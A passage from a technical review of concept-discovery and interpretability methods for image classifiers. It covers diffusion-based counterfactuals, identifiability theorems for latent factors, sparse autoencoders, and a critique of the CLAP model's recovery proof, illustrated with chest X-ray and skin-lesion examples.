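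CDCT varies one latent variable at a time, so it can miss a concept that involves several. In *Discovering Concept Directions from Diffusion-based Counterfactuals via Latent Clustering*, Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) instead encode each original photograph and its edited version, subtract one encoding from the other, and cluster the differences. The average of each cluster is a concept direction. This search is about five times faster than CDCT's, and six directions shown in the paper raised the probability of their target class in 70% to 85% of test images, though these figures count any increase, however small. Labels such as "reddish core with blue-gray dots" also suggest that some directions combine several changes, which brings back part of the difficulty with morphing.

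Other successors try to avoid training a new GAN for every classifier, which *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) names as one of StylEx's main drawbacks. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) uses a vision-language model to propose attributes and an existing text-to-image model to draw them. This needs no training, but it can test only the attributes that the vision-language model proposes. *DifCluE* (2025) uses only class labels to look for groups of images within each class and find a separate edit for each group. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) builds a classifier with named concepts into the diffusion model, so a user can switch concepts on and off. This design is closer to a concept bottleneck than to a method for explaining an existing classifier.

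### Does the edit reflect the classifier or the generator?

In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object that all these methods use one black box to explain another. An edited image may reflect what the generator tends to draw rather than how the classifier decides.

Running the classifier on the edited image shows how the score changes, but not which part of the edit caused the change. A generator trained on X-rays in which large hearts and dark films go together may darken the film whenever it enlarges the heart. If the classifier responds only to the darkness, a doctor who notices the larger heart will wrongly conclude that the classifier responds to heart size. The generator may also add faint artefacts that affect the score, or be unable to draw the relevant factor at all, like the generator that drew only healthy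 retinas.

Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) measured some of these effects in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. They trained a diffusion model with a control for each of seven features on a dermatologists' checklist, so they chose the concepts in advance. Turning up the control for irregular pigmentation raised a separate network's score for a bluish-white veil by 7.2 standard deviations, but raised its score for irregular pigmentation by 3.2. In an early test, around 80% of the generated images had colours outside the normal range. The researchers traced this to the starting noise and largely corrected it.

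The edits could reveal what a classifier had learned. The researchers trained 16 networks to detect one known feature each, using pairs of images that differed in that feature and were similar in the other six. The edits identified the right feature for all 16 networks, while TCAV identified it for 11. This is fairly strong evidence that such images don't reflect only the generator.

But 11 of 18 networks trained on shuffled melanoma labels responded most to the pigmentation control, even though they could not have learned anything about melanoma from those labels. The real melanoma classifiers responded about four times as strongly, after adjusting for the spread of each network's scores. A response to an edit therefore means little without a comparison to networks trained on shuffled labels. Changes in overall colour also contributed about as much to the real classifiers' stronger response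 as the change in pigmentation did.

Kelly and colleagues edit pixels directly instead of using a generator. For each image that the classifier labels diseased, they mask different regions to find a small set of pixels that is enough to produce that label. For an image that the classifier labels healthy, they find the most similar diseased image and note the values of the pixels in its set. They then place a small rectangle on the healthy image and gradually shift the pixels inside it towards those values until the label changes. If it doesn't change, they try a larger rectangle.

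On brain scans, the better version of the method flipped the classifier's prediction for 85% of images while staying within an LPIPS distance of 0.25 from the originals. On skin lesions it flipped 67% within a looser limit of 0.48. A GAN and a diffusion model did worse at these distances, though both flipped more skin images with larger changes. The GAN's edited images were also much more alike than the originals, which suggests that it applied the same learned transformation to every patient. The comparison did not include StylEx, and it favours methods designed to make small changes, as this one is.

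Kelly and colleagues accept the method's lack of realism because, if a tiny, medically meaningless change flips the classifier's diagnosis, that is a fault worth exposing. The rectangular shape of the edit and the collection of diseased images the method copies from still introduce biases. The researchers have not yet tested whether clinicians find the results useful.

The method also lacks the separate, recognisable attributes that StylEx provides. Each explanation is an altered patch in one image, and the viewer has to work out which property of the patch mattered, as with a heatmap. If a classifier relied on the exposure of an X-ray, the method might flip the classifier's decision by darkening part of the lung, and a doctor could easily mistake the dark patch for a sign of disease.

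## When can an unlabelled factor be recovered at all?

Suppose a program draws synthetic chest X-rays from two numbers, heart size z₁ and exposure z₂. It picks each one independently from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, which gives two mixtures of the factors:

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

b = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Each mixture has mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which for Gaussian factors mixed like this means that a and b, like z₁ and z₂, are independent standard Gaussians. A second program could pick a and b at random, convert them back into z₁ and z₂, and draw the X-ray as before. Both programs would produce the same images equally often, so no statistic of the images could distinguish them. A model that learned a and b would fit the data perfectly, but a latent traversal of a would change heart size and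 exposure together.

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) point out in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* that an ordinary VAE has this problem, because its decoder can undo the rotation as its first step. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove a general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many ways to turn them into new variables that have the same distribution but all change when any one of the original factors changes.

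The factors don't have to be Gaussian. If two independent factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, one can transform each to follow a bell curve, rotate the pair, and map the results back to the range 0 to 1. With a 45-degree rotation, the values (0.84, 0.50) become (1, 0), then (0.71, 0.71), and finally (0.76, 0.76). The new variables are again independent and evenly spread, but each depends on both original factors.

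The theorem shows that no method can recover the factors of every possible image-generating process from images alone. Real images may still have some structure that a method can exploit. Locatello and colleagues conclude that recovery needs assumptions about both the model and the data. The model's assumptions select one solution among many, and the data must satisfy those assumptions for that solution to be correct.

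### What counts as recovery

Leemann and colleagues define success for a network that someone has already trained. Write e = g(x) for the K activations of an image and z for its K factors. A discovery method returns a table M with one concept direction in each row, so Me is the list of concept scores. The method identifies the factors if it guarantees that, for every image,

Me = PSz

S multiplies each factor by a fixed non-zero number, and P changes their order. For example, an X-ray with heart size 2 and exposure 3 might get concept scores of (−3, 20). The first score is exposure with its sign reversed, and the second is heart size multiplied by ten. This would count as a success if every other image follows the same rule.

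An unlabelled factor can be recovered only if the activations e are weighted sums of all the factors z, so that e = Dz, where D is an invertible matrix. This makes the problem easier than the one in the impossibility theorem, because the factors can be mixed only linearly. But a 45-degree rotation is a linear mixture, so further assumptions are necessary. The setting also assumes that the number of factors is known and equals the number of activations, whereas an analyst with 1,024 activations has to guess how many factors there are.

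### Clues in the statistics

**Principal component analysis (PCA)** finds perpendicular directions along which the activations are uncorrelated. It recovers the factors if they are uncorrelated, have different variances, and are represented on the same scale along perpendicular directions in the activations. Suppose heart size has variance 4 and exposure has variance 1. The covariance of the mixtures a and b is then (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so PCA does not return them. If the variances were equal, the covariance would be zero and PCA could return the mixtures instead of the factors. Leemann and colleagues think a real network is rather unlikely to store its factors along perpendicular directions.

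**Independent component analysis (ICA)** allows any invertible D, but the factors must be fully independent and at most one of them may be Gaussian. It works because mixing independent non-Gaussian factors makes them dependent. Suppose half of all X-rays show a tube and half show a marker, independently, with each factor coded as 1 or −1. If both are present or both absent, a is ±√2 and b is 0. If only one is present, a is 0 and b is ±√2. These mixtures are uncorrelated but not independent, since b is always zero when a isn't, so only the original factors meet ICA's independence requirement.

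If patients with tubes also tend to have markers on their films, the true factors are not independent, and ICA may return a mixture that looks more independent. A shortcut depends on a correlation, such as the one between dark backgrounds and jack-o'-lanterns, so ICA's assumption of independence tends to fail in the cases where a developer most needs to recover the factors.

### Help from a label

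An additional observation for each image, called an auxiliary variable, can make up for the missing information. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) introduced this approach to nonlinear ICA. The variable can be a class label, the time or almost anything else that changes how the factors are distributed. The factors must be independent within each group that the variable defines.

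Suppose heart size and exposure both have variance 1 among healthy patients, but heart size has variance 4 among patients with heart failure. The mixtures a and b are independent in the healthy group but have a covariance of −1.5 in the heart failure group. Only the original factors are independent in both groups. If heart failure shifted the average heart size without changing the variance, the mixtures would also be independent in both groups, and independence still would not distinguish them from the original factors.

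Khemakhem and colleagues build this idea into a VAE by letting the bell curve for each latent variable depend on the label. Their theorem covers nonlinear image-generating processes, as long as different factor values never give the same image. The model can then recover the factors but not their order, and it may stretch a factor's scale unevenly, so one unit of the latent variable may mean a larger change for small hearts than for large ones. If the groups differ only in their averages, the latent variables may still be an unknown linear mixture of the factors. Class labels can serve as the auxiliary variable, so the method needs no concept labels. CLAP, by Taeb and colleagues, also trains with class labels and has its own recovery theorem.

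These guarantees hold as the number of images tends to infinity. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that they give no guidance on how many images are enough. The factors may also not be independent within each group, for example if the sickest patients have both larger hearts and darker films.

Most results of this kind need about as many groups as there are factors, which could be a very large number for real photographs. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, need fewer because they recover only selected concepts. They treat a concept as a direction in a latent space, and assume that someone has collected a general set of images and further sets filtered, perhaps imprecisely, for particular concepts. Under mild conditions, recovering n concepts requires only n + 2 sets, however many other factors the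 images contain and even if the factors are correlated. A collection of dark films can reveal the direction for darkness, but a factor that nobody filtered for remains unidentified, as with a known-concept probe.

### Clues in the pixels

Leemann and colleagues prove two further theorems based on each factor's effect on the pixels. These theorems make no assumptions about how the factors are distributed, so they allow correlated and Gaussian factors.

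Factors have **disjoint mechanisms** when small changes to different factors never alter the same pixels in an image. For example, changing the colour of a bird's wings alters one set of pixels, and changing the colour of its legs alters another. These sets can differ between images, so the bird doesn't have to be in the same position in each one.

The method computes an input gradient for each concept score, which gives one heatmap per concept, and looks for directions whose heatmaps don't overlap. For example, suppose an image has two pixels with values z₁ and z₂, and a network has activations e₁ = z₁ + z₂ and e₂ = z₁ − z₂. The heatmaps of e₁ and e₂ are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which overlap completely. The sum e₁ + e₂ equals 2z₁ and has the heatmap (2, 0), while the difference e₁ − e₂ equals 2z₂ and has the heatmap (0, 2). These two heatmaps don't overlap, and their directions correspond to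 the two factors.

For a real network, the method minimises

L(M) = average over images of ‖RRᵀ − I‖²

Each row of R is one concept's heatmap, with its values made positive and scaled to length 1. The off-diagonal entries of RRᵀ measure how much each pair of heatmaps overlaps. I is the identity matrix. In the example, the loss falls from 2 to 0.

Exposure violates the assumption because it changes every pixel, including those of the heart. **Independent mechanisms** is a weaker assumption that allows effects to overlap if they are orthogonal, meaning that their pixel-by-pixel products sum to zero. In a two-pixel image, brightness might raise both pixels, (1, 1), while contrast raises one and lowers the other, (1, −1). These effects overlap at both pixels but are orthogonal, because (1 × 1) + (1 × −1) = 0.

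Orthogonality alone is not always enough, though. Leemann and colleagues give the example of a sky with one factor for its left half and another for its right half. If both always affect their pixels in the same way, the factors could equally be "whole sky" (left plus right) and "left minus right". The paper's own alternative is "upper sky" and "lower sky", which is loose because no mixture of left and right brightness gives upper and lower brightness.

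Suppose the heatmaps for left and right both have length 1 in one photograph. Multiplying the heatmaps for "whole sky" and "left minus right" then gives 1² − 1² = 0, so these mixtures pass the test. If the lengths are 2 and 1 in another photograph, the result is 2² − 1² = 3, and the mixtures fail. The theorem therefore also requires non-equal magnitude ratios, which means there must be two images between which the squared length of each factor's heatmap changes by a different ratio. Here the ratios are 4 for the left half and 1 for the right.

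The disjoint criterion would pick the left and right halves without this condition, since their heatmaps don't overlap. But if the program that drew the sky had one control for overall brightness and another for the difference between the halves, the method would still return left and right, with a loss of zero. So a loss of zero doesn't confirm that the assumption holds. Leemann and colleagues accept that most real images don't strictly satisfy either assumption, and that the quality of the results depends on how badly the images violate them.

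### What a classifier keeps

An analyst can compute how a network responds to pixels, but not how the unknown factors produced them. To connect the two, the theorems about mechanisms assume a **faithful encoder**, a term unrelated to the faithfulness of an explanation. Such a network meets two requirements:

- Its activations contain all the factors as weighted sums, e = Dz with D invertible.
- It is "lazy", which means that its activations don't respond to any small change in the pixels that the factors could not produce.

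If the network isn't lazy, the heatmap for heart size could include pixels that heart size never affects, and it might overlap needlessly with other heatmaps. A network whose score changes when someone adds faint speckle to an X-ray probably isn't lazy in this sense.

The first requirement is also doubtful for a classifier, because training rewards it only for predicting labels. If exposure doesn't help, the network may produce the same activations for a dark film and a bright one, and no method could then recover exposure from them. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, work out what an ideal classifier keeps. They assume that the true class probabilities come from weighted sums of the factors, and that training finds the best possible solution. The activations that feed the final linear step are then

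Az + a remainder that has no effect on the class scores

Az contains n′ independent combinations of the factors, where n′ is the number of independent combinations on which the labels depend. Suppose there are four factors and three classes, "healthy", disease 1 and disease 2. Relative to "healthy", the score for disease 1 is z₁ + z₂ and the score for disease 2 is z₃. Then n′ is 2, and the network will keep z₁ + z₂ and z₃. It may lose z₄, and it might not store z₁ and z₂ separately.

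Since only differences between class scores matter, n′ is at most the number of classes minus one. A network that sorts X-rays into normal and abnormal is therefore guaranteed to keep one number. It may keep much more, but the theorem doesn't cover the rest, which may depend nonlinearly on the factors.

Losing z₄ is harmless if the aim is to find out what the classifier uses, but combining z₁ and z₂ is a problem. If z₁ is heart size and z₂ is the presence of a tube, both affect every prediction of disease 1, but no direction in Az represents either alone, so a correct description of the classifier would involve a concept that matches no single factor in the images.

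A network with fewer than n′ activations has a different problem, because its best solution is generally nonlinear. Zhou and Klindt tested this with n′ = 8 and between 2 and 10 activations. With fewer than 8 activations, a nonlinear encoder predicted the labels better than a linear one, and with 8 or more, both were almost perfect. The problem is unlikely to affect a chest X-ray classifier with 1,024 activations and five conditions.

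They also prove that single activations can match single factors, but only under strict conditions. There must be exactly as many activations as factors, and every factor must matter for the labels. Both activations and factors must be non-negative. Training must favour small activations, and the factors must follow a particular distribution within each class. In simulations, activations still matched factors when some of these conditions were moderately violated, but the match became much worse when factors could be negative.

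### Factors that are rarely present

A network can store more factors than it has activations if only a few are present in each image. Suppose two activations encode three factors along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and an image has activations (2, 2). If only one factor can be present at a time, it must be the third, with strength 2. If two can be present, the image might instead contain the first and second factors, each with strength 2.

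Zhou and Klindt show that a classifier's activations determine every factor when at most k are present at once and no two such combinations affect the labels in the same way. Every factor must therefore affect the labels, and n′ must be at least 2k. If ten factors can appear in one image, n′ must be at least 20, so the task needs at least 21 classes. The assumption that at most k factors are present at once suits tubes and markers better than heart size or exposure, which have a value in every X-ray.

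The theorem describes how to find the factors once the directions are known, although the paper presents it as an explanation for the success of sparse autoencoders and the abstract refers to perfect recovery by dictionary learning. In a simulation where dictionary learning had to find the directions itself, the recovered factors had an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true ones when only one factor was present at a time. The correlation fell notably as more were present.

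*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) sets a lower standard that researchers can test without knowing the factors. It calls a sparse autoencoder nearly identifiable if two separate training runs on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and almost the same amount of each entry in each image, apart from order and sign. If two runs disagree, at least one must be wrong. Even if they agree, their entries may not match real factors, since both runs could have learned the same mixture. Rocchi and colleagues' comparison with a bottleneck model's concepts can provide some evidence of a match, but only for the few factors that have labels.

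Even identical dictionaries aren't enough. With the three directions above, one encoder could describe the activations (2, 2) as (2, 2, 0) and another as (0, 0, 2), and both would rebuild them exactly. The cause is that the amounts (1, 1, −1) add up to (0, 0), so an encoder can add or subtract multiples of them without changing the activations. Nelson and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition on the dictionary D and the amounts u:

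(1 − δ)‖u‖² ≤ ‖Du‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖u‖²

When δ is small, this condition means the entries involved are nearly perpendicular. For any two observed images, it has to hold only among the entries active in at least one of them, so it is practical to measure. If it holds and the entries occur in sufficiently varied combinations and amounts, two autoencoders that reconstruct the activations almost perfectly must nearly agree.

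The researchers changed a standard Top-K autoencoder in three steps, first allowing negative amounts, then adding a penalty for entries far from perpendicular, and finally using an encoder that repeatedly refines its answer. They then compared separate training runs on synthetic activations, which were sums of entries from a known random dictionary, and on activations from DINOv2, an image encoder. "Dictionary" is the average similarity of matched entries, and "active entries" is the share of entries active in either run that were active in both.

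| | Synthetic: dictionary | Synthetic: active entries | DINOv2: dictionary | DINOv2: active entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| With negative amounts | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| With the multi-step encoder as well | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

On synthetic activations, the full design made the runs agree almost perfectly. On DINOv2, it rebuilt the activations most accurately but produced the least agreement. Nelson and colleagues suspect that different training runs reach different solutions. Unlike the synthetic activations, real ones may also not be sums of a few fixed directions. Even in the best case for DINOv2, over 40% of the entries active in either run were active in only one.

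## Can a classifier be trained to predict from factors it discovers itself?

Khemakhem and colleagues used labels to help a VAE recover factors, but their encoder needs the label as an input, so it can't diagnose a new patient. Taeb and colleagues designed CLAP (Concept Learning and Prediction) to recover factors and predict labels with the same model. It learns from images and disease labels alone, and predicts the diseases with a simple classifier that takes the discovered factors as inputs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) sorts self-explaining models into five families, based on attributions, functions, concepts, prototypes or rules. CLAP belongs to the concept-based family.

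### How CLAP assumes an X-ray comes about

A disease changes certain properties of the body, such as the shape of the heart, and these **core factors** show up in the X-ray. **Style factors**, such as the peculiarities of the scanner, also affect the picture but don't depend on the disease. Write y for a patient's labels, with all the yes-or-no answers taken together. The model is

z_j ~ N(m_j(y), V_j(y)) for each core factor j

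s ~ N(m, G) for the style factors

x = f(z, s) + noise

N(m, V) is a bell curve with mean m and variance V. Among patients with the same labels, the core factors are independent of one another. The style factors may be correlated, but their means m and covariances G are the same for every y.

"Core" therefore means that a factor depends on the label, not that it is medically relevant. If a hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine, the type of machine depends on the label, so it counts as a core factor. This definition suits a developer looking for shortcuts, but the term could mislead a doctor.

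### Two autoencoders and one decoder

CLAP's first autoencoder makes the predictions. Its encoder q sees only the image, and training maximises

L_p = E[log p(x | z, s)] + E[log p(y | z)] − KL(q(z, s | x) ‖ p(z, s))

E is an average over values, weighted by the probability the encoder assigns them. The first term rewards an accurate copy of the image, and the second rewards correct labels. The third penalises values that deviate from the expected distribution, which is a mixture of bell curves, one for each label.

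This autoencoder can mix the factors and still allow good predictions. For example, if the best score for a disease is 2z₁ + z₂ for factors z₁ and z₂, a classifier can compute the same score from two mixtures, as 1.5(z₁ + z₂) + 0.5(z₁ − z₂).

The second autoencoder is there to rule out such mixtures. Its encoder r sees both the image and the label:

L_cl = E[log p(x | z, s)] − KL(r(z, s | x, y) ‖ p(z, s | y))

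The values now have to fit the bell curves for that patient's own labels, with independent core variables.

Both autoencoders use the same decoder. Because it has to rebuild the image from either encoder's values, training pushes the encoders to give each variable the same meaning. After training, only the first encoder is needed for predictions.

Nobody knows the number of factors in advance, so the analyst allows too many. Taeb and colleagues used 10 core and 20 style variables. The full objective then subtracts a penalty:

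L_CLAP = L_p + L_cl − λρ

Here ρ counts the variables that the decoder or the classifier uses. A core variable used by both is counted once, so a single variable for heart shape gives a lower ρ than one for drawing the heart and another for predicting from it. The experiments replace the count with a smoother penalty.

| Part | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Predictive autoencoder | The remaining encoder needs the label, so it can't diagnose a new patient |
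| Autoencoder that sees the label | Predictions stay accurate, but one traversal changes several factors at once |
| Shared decoder | The predictive encoder is free to return to mixtures |
| Penalty | Some variables draw the image and others predict the label |

The second and fourth rows report tests on synthetic pictures, and the other two follow from the design.

The analyst also has to choose how much weight to give each term. The weight on prediction ranged from 10 to 200 across datasets, and Taeb and colleagues picked the settings by looking at traversals of the training images. This method uses no test data, but people may prefer settings that produce the concepts they expected to see.

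### What the labels contribute

Take two core factors and suppose that the model has learned linear mixtures of them:

u = az₁ + bz₂

v = cz₁ + dz₂

The mixtures fit CLAP's model only if they are uncorrelated under every label. For a label under which the factors have variances V₁ and V₂, their covariance is acV₁ + bdV₂. Let the variances be (1, 4) for healthy patients and (4, 1) for sick ones. Then

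ac + 4bd = 0

4ac + bd = 0

The only solution is ac = 0 and bd = 0. Since u and v together must preserve both factors, each must be a multiple of a different factor, so the labels determine the factors except for their order and scale.

Now change the variances for sick patients to (2, 8):

ac + 4bd = 0

2ac + 8bd = 0

The second equation is the first one doubled, so the second label adds no new constraint. The mixtures u = z₁ + z₂/2 and v = z₂/2 − z₁ have ac = −1 and bd = ¼, so they are uncorrelated in both groups. Traversing u would change both factors.

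The formal condition uses the ratio of each core factor's variances under two label values. These ratios must all differ from one another, and none may equal 1.

| Variances, first label | Variances, second label | Ratios | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | (4, 1) | ¼ and 4 | Yes |
| (1, 4) | (2, 8) | ½ and ½ | No, the ratios are equal |
| (1, 4) | (1, 8) | 1 and ½ | No, one ratio is 1 |

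The third row fails the condition because the first core factor has a ratio of 1, as does every style factor, so variances alone couldn't separate it from them. Taeb and colleagues note that the condition can be relaxed to let different pairs of labels separate different factors.

A change in the mean alone isn't enough, as in the theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues. Nobody can check the ratios before training, because the factors haven't been measured.

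### What the theorem says, and where it fails

According to the theorem, CLAP's predictive encoder returns the core factors up to order and scale, with no superfluous ones, and its classifier predicts as well as anything could from the whole image. The assumptions are:

- The data follow CLAP's model, without noise.
- The image-generating function f and the decoder are continuous, and different factor values never produce the same image.
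- Some pair of label values meets the variance condition.
- The simple classifier can express the best possible prediction of y from the core factors.
- The model has at least as many core variables as there are core factors, and likewise for style.
- The number of images tends to infinity, λ shrinks towards zero, and training finds the best solution overall.

At the optimum, the decoder reproduces the distribution of images for every label, so the learned variables must be a function of the true factors that maps normal distributions to normal distributions. The proof relies on the claim that any such function is linear. The variance argument then determines the learned variables except for their order and scale. The same decoder can be optimal for both autoencoders, so both encoders invert it and return the same values. The penalty removes the surplus variables.

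The step to linearity is wrong. Take three core factors with variances (1, 1, 1) under one label and (2, 3, 4) under another. The ratios are ½, ⅓ and ¼, so the condition holds. Now let every point (z₁, z₂, z₃) move for a short time t at these speeds:

dz₁/dt = −z₂z₃

dz₂/dt = 3z₁z₃

dz₃/dt = −2z₁z₂

The movement preserves both z₁² + z₂² + z₃² and z₁²/2 + z₂²/3 + z₃²/4. The two bell curves depend only on these sums, and the movement also preserves volume, so both distributions are unchanged. A decoder that first reversed this movement would fit the images perfectly under both labels, but its variables would still be mixtures, because each new coordinate depends on all three old ones.

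So two label values are enough when the mixing is linear, but not in general when it is curved, as it usually is in a neural network. Taeb and colleagues present needing few labels as an advantage over Khemakhem and colleagues, whose theorem would need at least 2k label values for k latent variables, or 60 for the 30 variables in CLAP. The example suggests that curved mixing does require some of those extra values. More labels may well be enough, since each one adds a distribution that a curved mixture has to preserve. Fourteen yes-or-no labels allow 16,384 combinations, though many may never occur. In one of the synthetic tests, recovery got worse when CLAP had a single label instead of several.

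A second problem concerns the classifier. Suppose that a core factor has mean 0 in both groups, variance 1 in healthy patients and variance 4 in sick ones, and that the groups are equally large. The log-odds of disease are then

3z²/8 − 0.69

At z = 0 this is −0.69, which favours "healthy", but at z = 2 and z = −2 it is 0.81, which favours "sick". A linear score can't be high at both ends and low in the middle. The variance condition therefore requires differences that make a linear classifier suboptimal, so with a single yes-or-no label the theorem's assumptions cannot all hold for the linear classifier in the experiments. Adding a squared term for each concept would fix this, and the score would still be a sum with one part per concept.

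An appendix extends the recovery result to noisy images, but not the prediction result. The extension requires that the Fourier transform of the noise distribution, which describes the distribution as a sum of waves, is never negative. The argument also divides by this transform, so it must never be zero. Gaussian noise centred on zero meets both requirements. With noise, the encoder that sees the label can recover the right range of likely values for a factor instead of its exact value. The extension relies on the same step to linearity.

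### Reading the weights

In this invented example for "infiltration", the weight is a concept's global importance and the contribution is its local importance:

| Concept | Weight | Patient's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung shape | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Heart shape | 0.5 | −2 | −1.0 |

Lung shape has the larger weight, but heart shape matters more for this patient and lowers the score.

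Even if the theorem held, it would not determine the scale of each concept, so the weights in the table can't be compared directly. Another training run might return lung shape at half the scale, with a value of 0.25 for the same patient and a weight of 1.6. The contribution is still 0.4, but the weight has doubled. To compare weights, an analyst should first multiply each one by its concept's standard deviation. The zero point is also arbitrary, because the bell curves can have any mean, so it is safer to measure each contribution relative to the average patient.

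### Other classifiers that learn their own concepts

In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) let the weights change from image to image:

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θ_k(x)h_k(x)

An autoencoder learns the concepts h, and another network computes the weights θ. This can express more than a fixed linear classifier, but it could also make the explanation empty. If every h were always 1, the weights would do all the work. A penalty discourages this by keeping the following quantity small:

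‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖

J(x) contains the gradient of each concept with respect to the pixels. The penalty is small if, near x, the output changes as it would with constant weights. If every h were always 1, J would be zero and the penalty would equal the size of the output's gradient, which would discourage the trick.

The method shows each concept through the training images that score highest on it. On handwritten digits, one concept's images shared a diagonal stroke and were mostly 7s. But a set of example images can be hard to interpret because the images differ in many ways, as Taeb and colleagues found on synthetic pictures. Because the weights vary, no single weight expresses a concept's importance for the whole population.

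*Capturing Label Characteristics in VAEs* (Joy, Schmon and colleagues, 2020) introduces CCVAE, a VAE with a separate block of latent variables for each label, designed mainly for editing images. The classifier for "smiling", for example, receives only the smiling block, so the information it uses must be stored there. A further block holds everything unrelated to the labels. The model can learn from partly labelled data. On chest X-rays, its accuracy was 0.809 with labels for 0.4% of the images and 0.826 with labels for all of them.

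CCVAE's encoder takes only the image, so it can predict for new patients, although Taeb and colleagues list it among methods that need the label as a direct input. The more important difference is that CCVAE gives each label its own block of variables, whereas CLAP lets several labels share a factor. If heart shape matters for five diseases, CCVAE has to store information about it in five blocks. A block can also combine several properties. In photographs of faces, the "necktie" block also captured whether the person wore a shirt or had a bare neck.

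Wang, Hou and Chen combine labelled concepts with unlabelled ones in *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis* (2024). For skin lesions, the labelled concepts are the seven items on a dermatologists' checklist. Each concept, known or unknown, has its own small layer that picks out relevant features and produces a score, and a final layer predicts the diagnosis from all the scores. Training minimises

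λ₁ × (error on the diagnosis) + (error on the known concepts) + λ₂ × (similarity between concepts)

The last term pushes the vector for each unknown concept away from the vectors for all other concepts, known and unknown.

On 827 images of moles and melanomas, the model reached an AUC of 0.94 for diagnosis, one to two percentage points above an ordinary network. Without the similarity term, diagnosis got worse but detection of the known concepts improved. When Wang and colleagues set high concept scores to zero, performance fell to chance in the most extreme case. They take this as evidence of faithfulness, but the final layer receives only the scores, so it had to depend on them.

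Wang and colleagues show the unknown concepts as heatmaps labelled C1 and C2, and leave describing them to future work. Although their vectors point in different directions, C1 and C2 aren't necessarily different properties of the image, and neither is necessarily a single property. They can carry any information that improves the diagnosis, much like the extra information that leaks through the scores of an ordinary bottleneck.

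| | Labels it learns from | How concepts lead to a prediction | How a user sees a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | Diseases | Fixed weights | Latent traversal |
| Self-explaining network | Diseases or other classes | Weights that vary by image | Example images |
| CCVAE | Diseases or other attributes, possibly for only some images | One block of variables per label | Latent traversal |
| Concept complement bottleneck | Diseases and some concepts | Fixed final layer | Name and heatmap, or heatmap alone |

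Most newer bottlenecks with discovered concepts, including the models by Schrodi and colleagues and by De Santis and colleagues, instead extract the concepts from a trained network's activations. These two models work on large collections of everyday photographs, whereas CLAP's experiments used images of 64 by 64 pixels. But the ambiguity of the extraction step carries over to their concepts.

### Do findings vary independently given a disease?

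CLAP's model requires core factors to be independent among patients with the same labels. This is a weaker requirement than ICA's independence across all patients, which can fail when a disease changes both the heart and the lungs. Taeb and colleagues say only that core factors "may often vary independently" given a disease, and they offer no medical data to support this.

Differences in severity are one reason for doubt. Suppose that heart size (z₁) and fluid in the lungs (z₂) are independent in healthy patients, each with variance 1. In heart failure, severity adds the same amount to both, and this amount varies between patients with variance 1. Both factors then have variance 2 in sick patients, and their covariance is 1. But the 45-degree mixtures a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₂ − z₁)/√2 are uncorrelated in both groups. The variance of a rises from 1 in healthy patients to 3 in sick ones,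 while b has the same mean and variance in both. CLAP's model fits these mixtures perfectly, with a as the only core factor and b as a style factor. Traversing a would enlarge the heart and add fluid at the same time.

A doctor might accept "severity" as a sensible concept, but it wouldn't show whether the classifier relies on the heart or the fluid. The problem wouldn't show up in the objective either, because the fit is perfect. Labels that graded the disease would reduce the problem, because patients with the same grade differ less in severity. Age and body size could create similar correlations.

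### Can only a built-in explanation carry a guarantee?

Taeb and colleagues also argue that post-hoc methods, by construction, "cannot come with statistical inference guarantees" and cannot ensure that their concepts match the ground truth. Leemann and colleagues proved that post-hoc methods can ensure this match under their own assumptions. Two of their theorems allow correlated factors, which CLAP's model permits only when the labels account for the correlation.

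Those theorems make demanding assumptions about the network and the pixels. Both approaches offer guarantees only under certain assumptions, so the better choice depends on which assumptions are more plausible for the images at hand. In chest X-rays, exposure violates the strictest of the pixel assumptions but isn't a problem for CLAP. Severity is a problem for CLAP, but the correlation it introduces doesn't by itself invalidate the pixel-based theorems.

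CLAP has an advantage in faithfulness because its scores are sums over its concepts, so each concept's contribution is known exactly. But as with the rebuilt models of Schrodi and colleagues, this holds only for CLAP's own predictions, not for those of a classifier already in use. Training CLAP on that classifier's outputs instead of the diagnoses wouldn't guarantee a faithful explanation of it, because CLAP could reproduce those outputs from different evidence.

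## How well do these methods recover known factors in synthetic images?

CLAP's recovery theorem has a gap in its proof, and the theorems for trained networks require demanding assumptions. The methods might still work in practice, but researchers can't check this on ordinary photographs or X-rays, whose true factors are unknown. *Measuring What Matters* notes that very few real datasets even have concept labels. Researchers therefore test recovery on images whose factors they set or recorded.

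### The test images and their labels

| Dataset | What the images show | Known factors |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | A drawn object in a room | Colours of floor, wall and object; the object's size and shape; orientation |
| MPI3D | An object on a robot arm, in drawn and photographed versions | The object's colour, shape and size; camera height; background colour; two positions of the arm |
| SmallNORB | Objects in black and white | Type of object, lighting, and the camera's height and angle |
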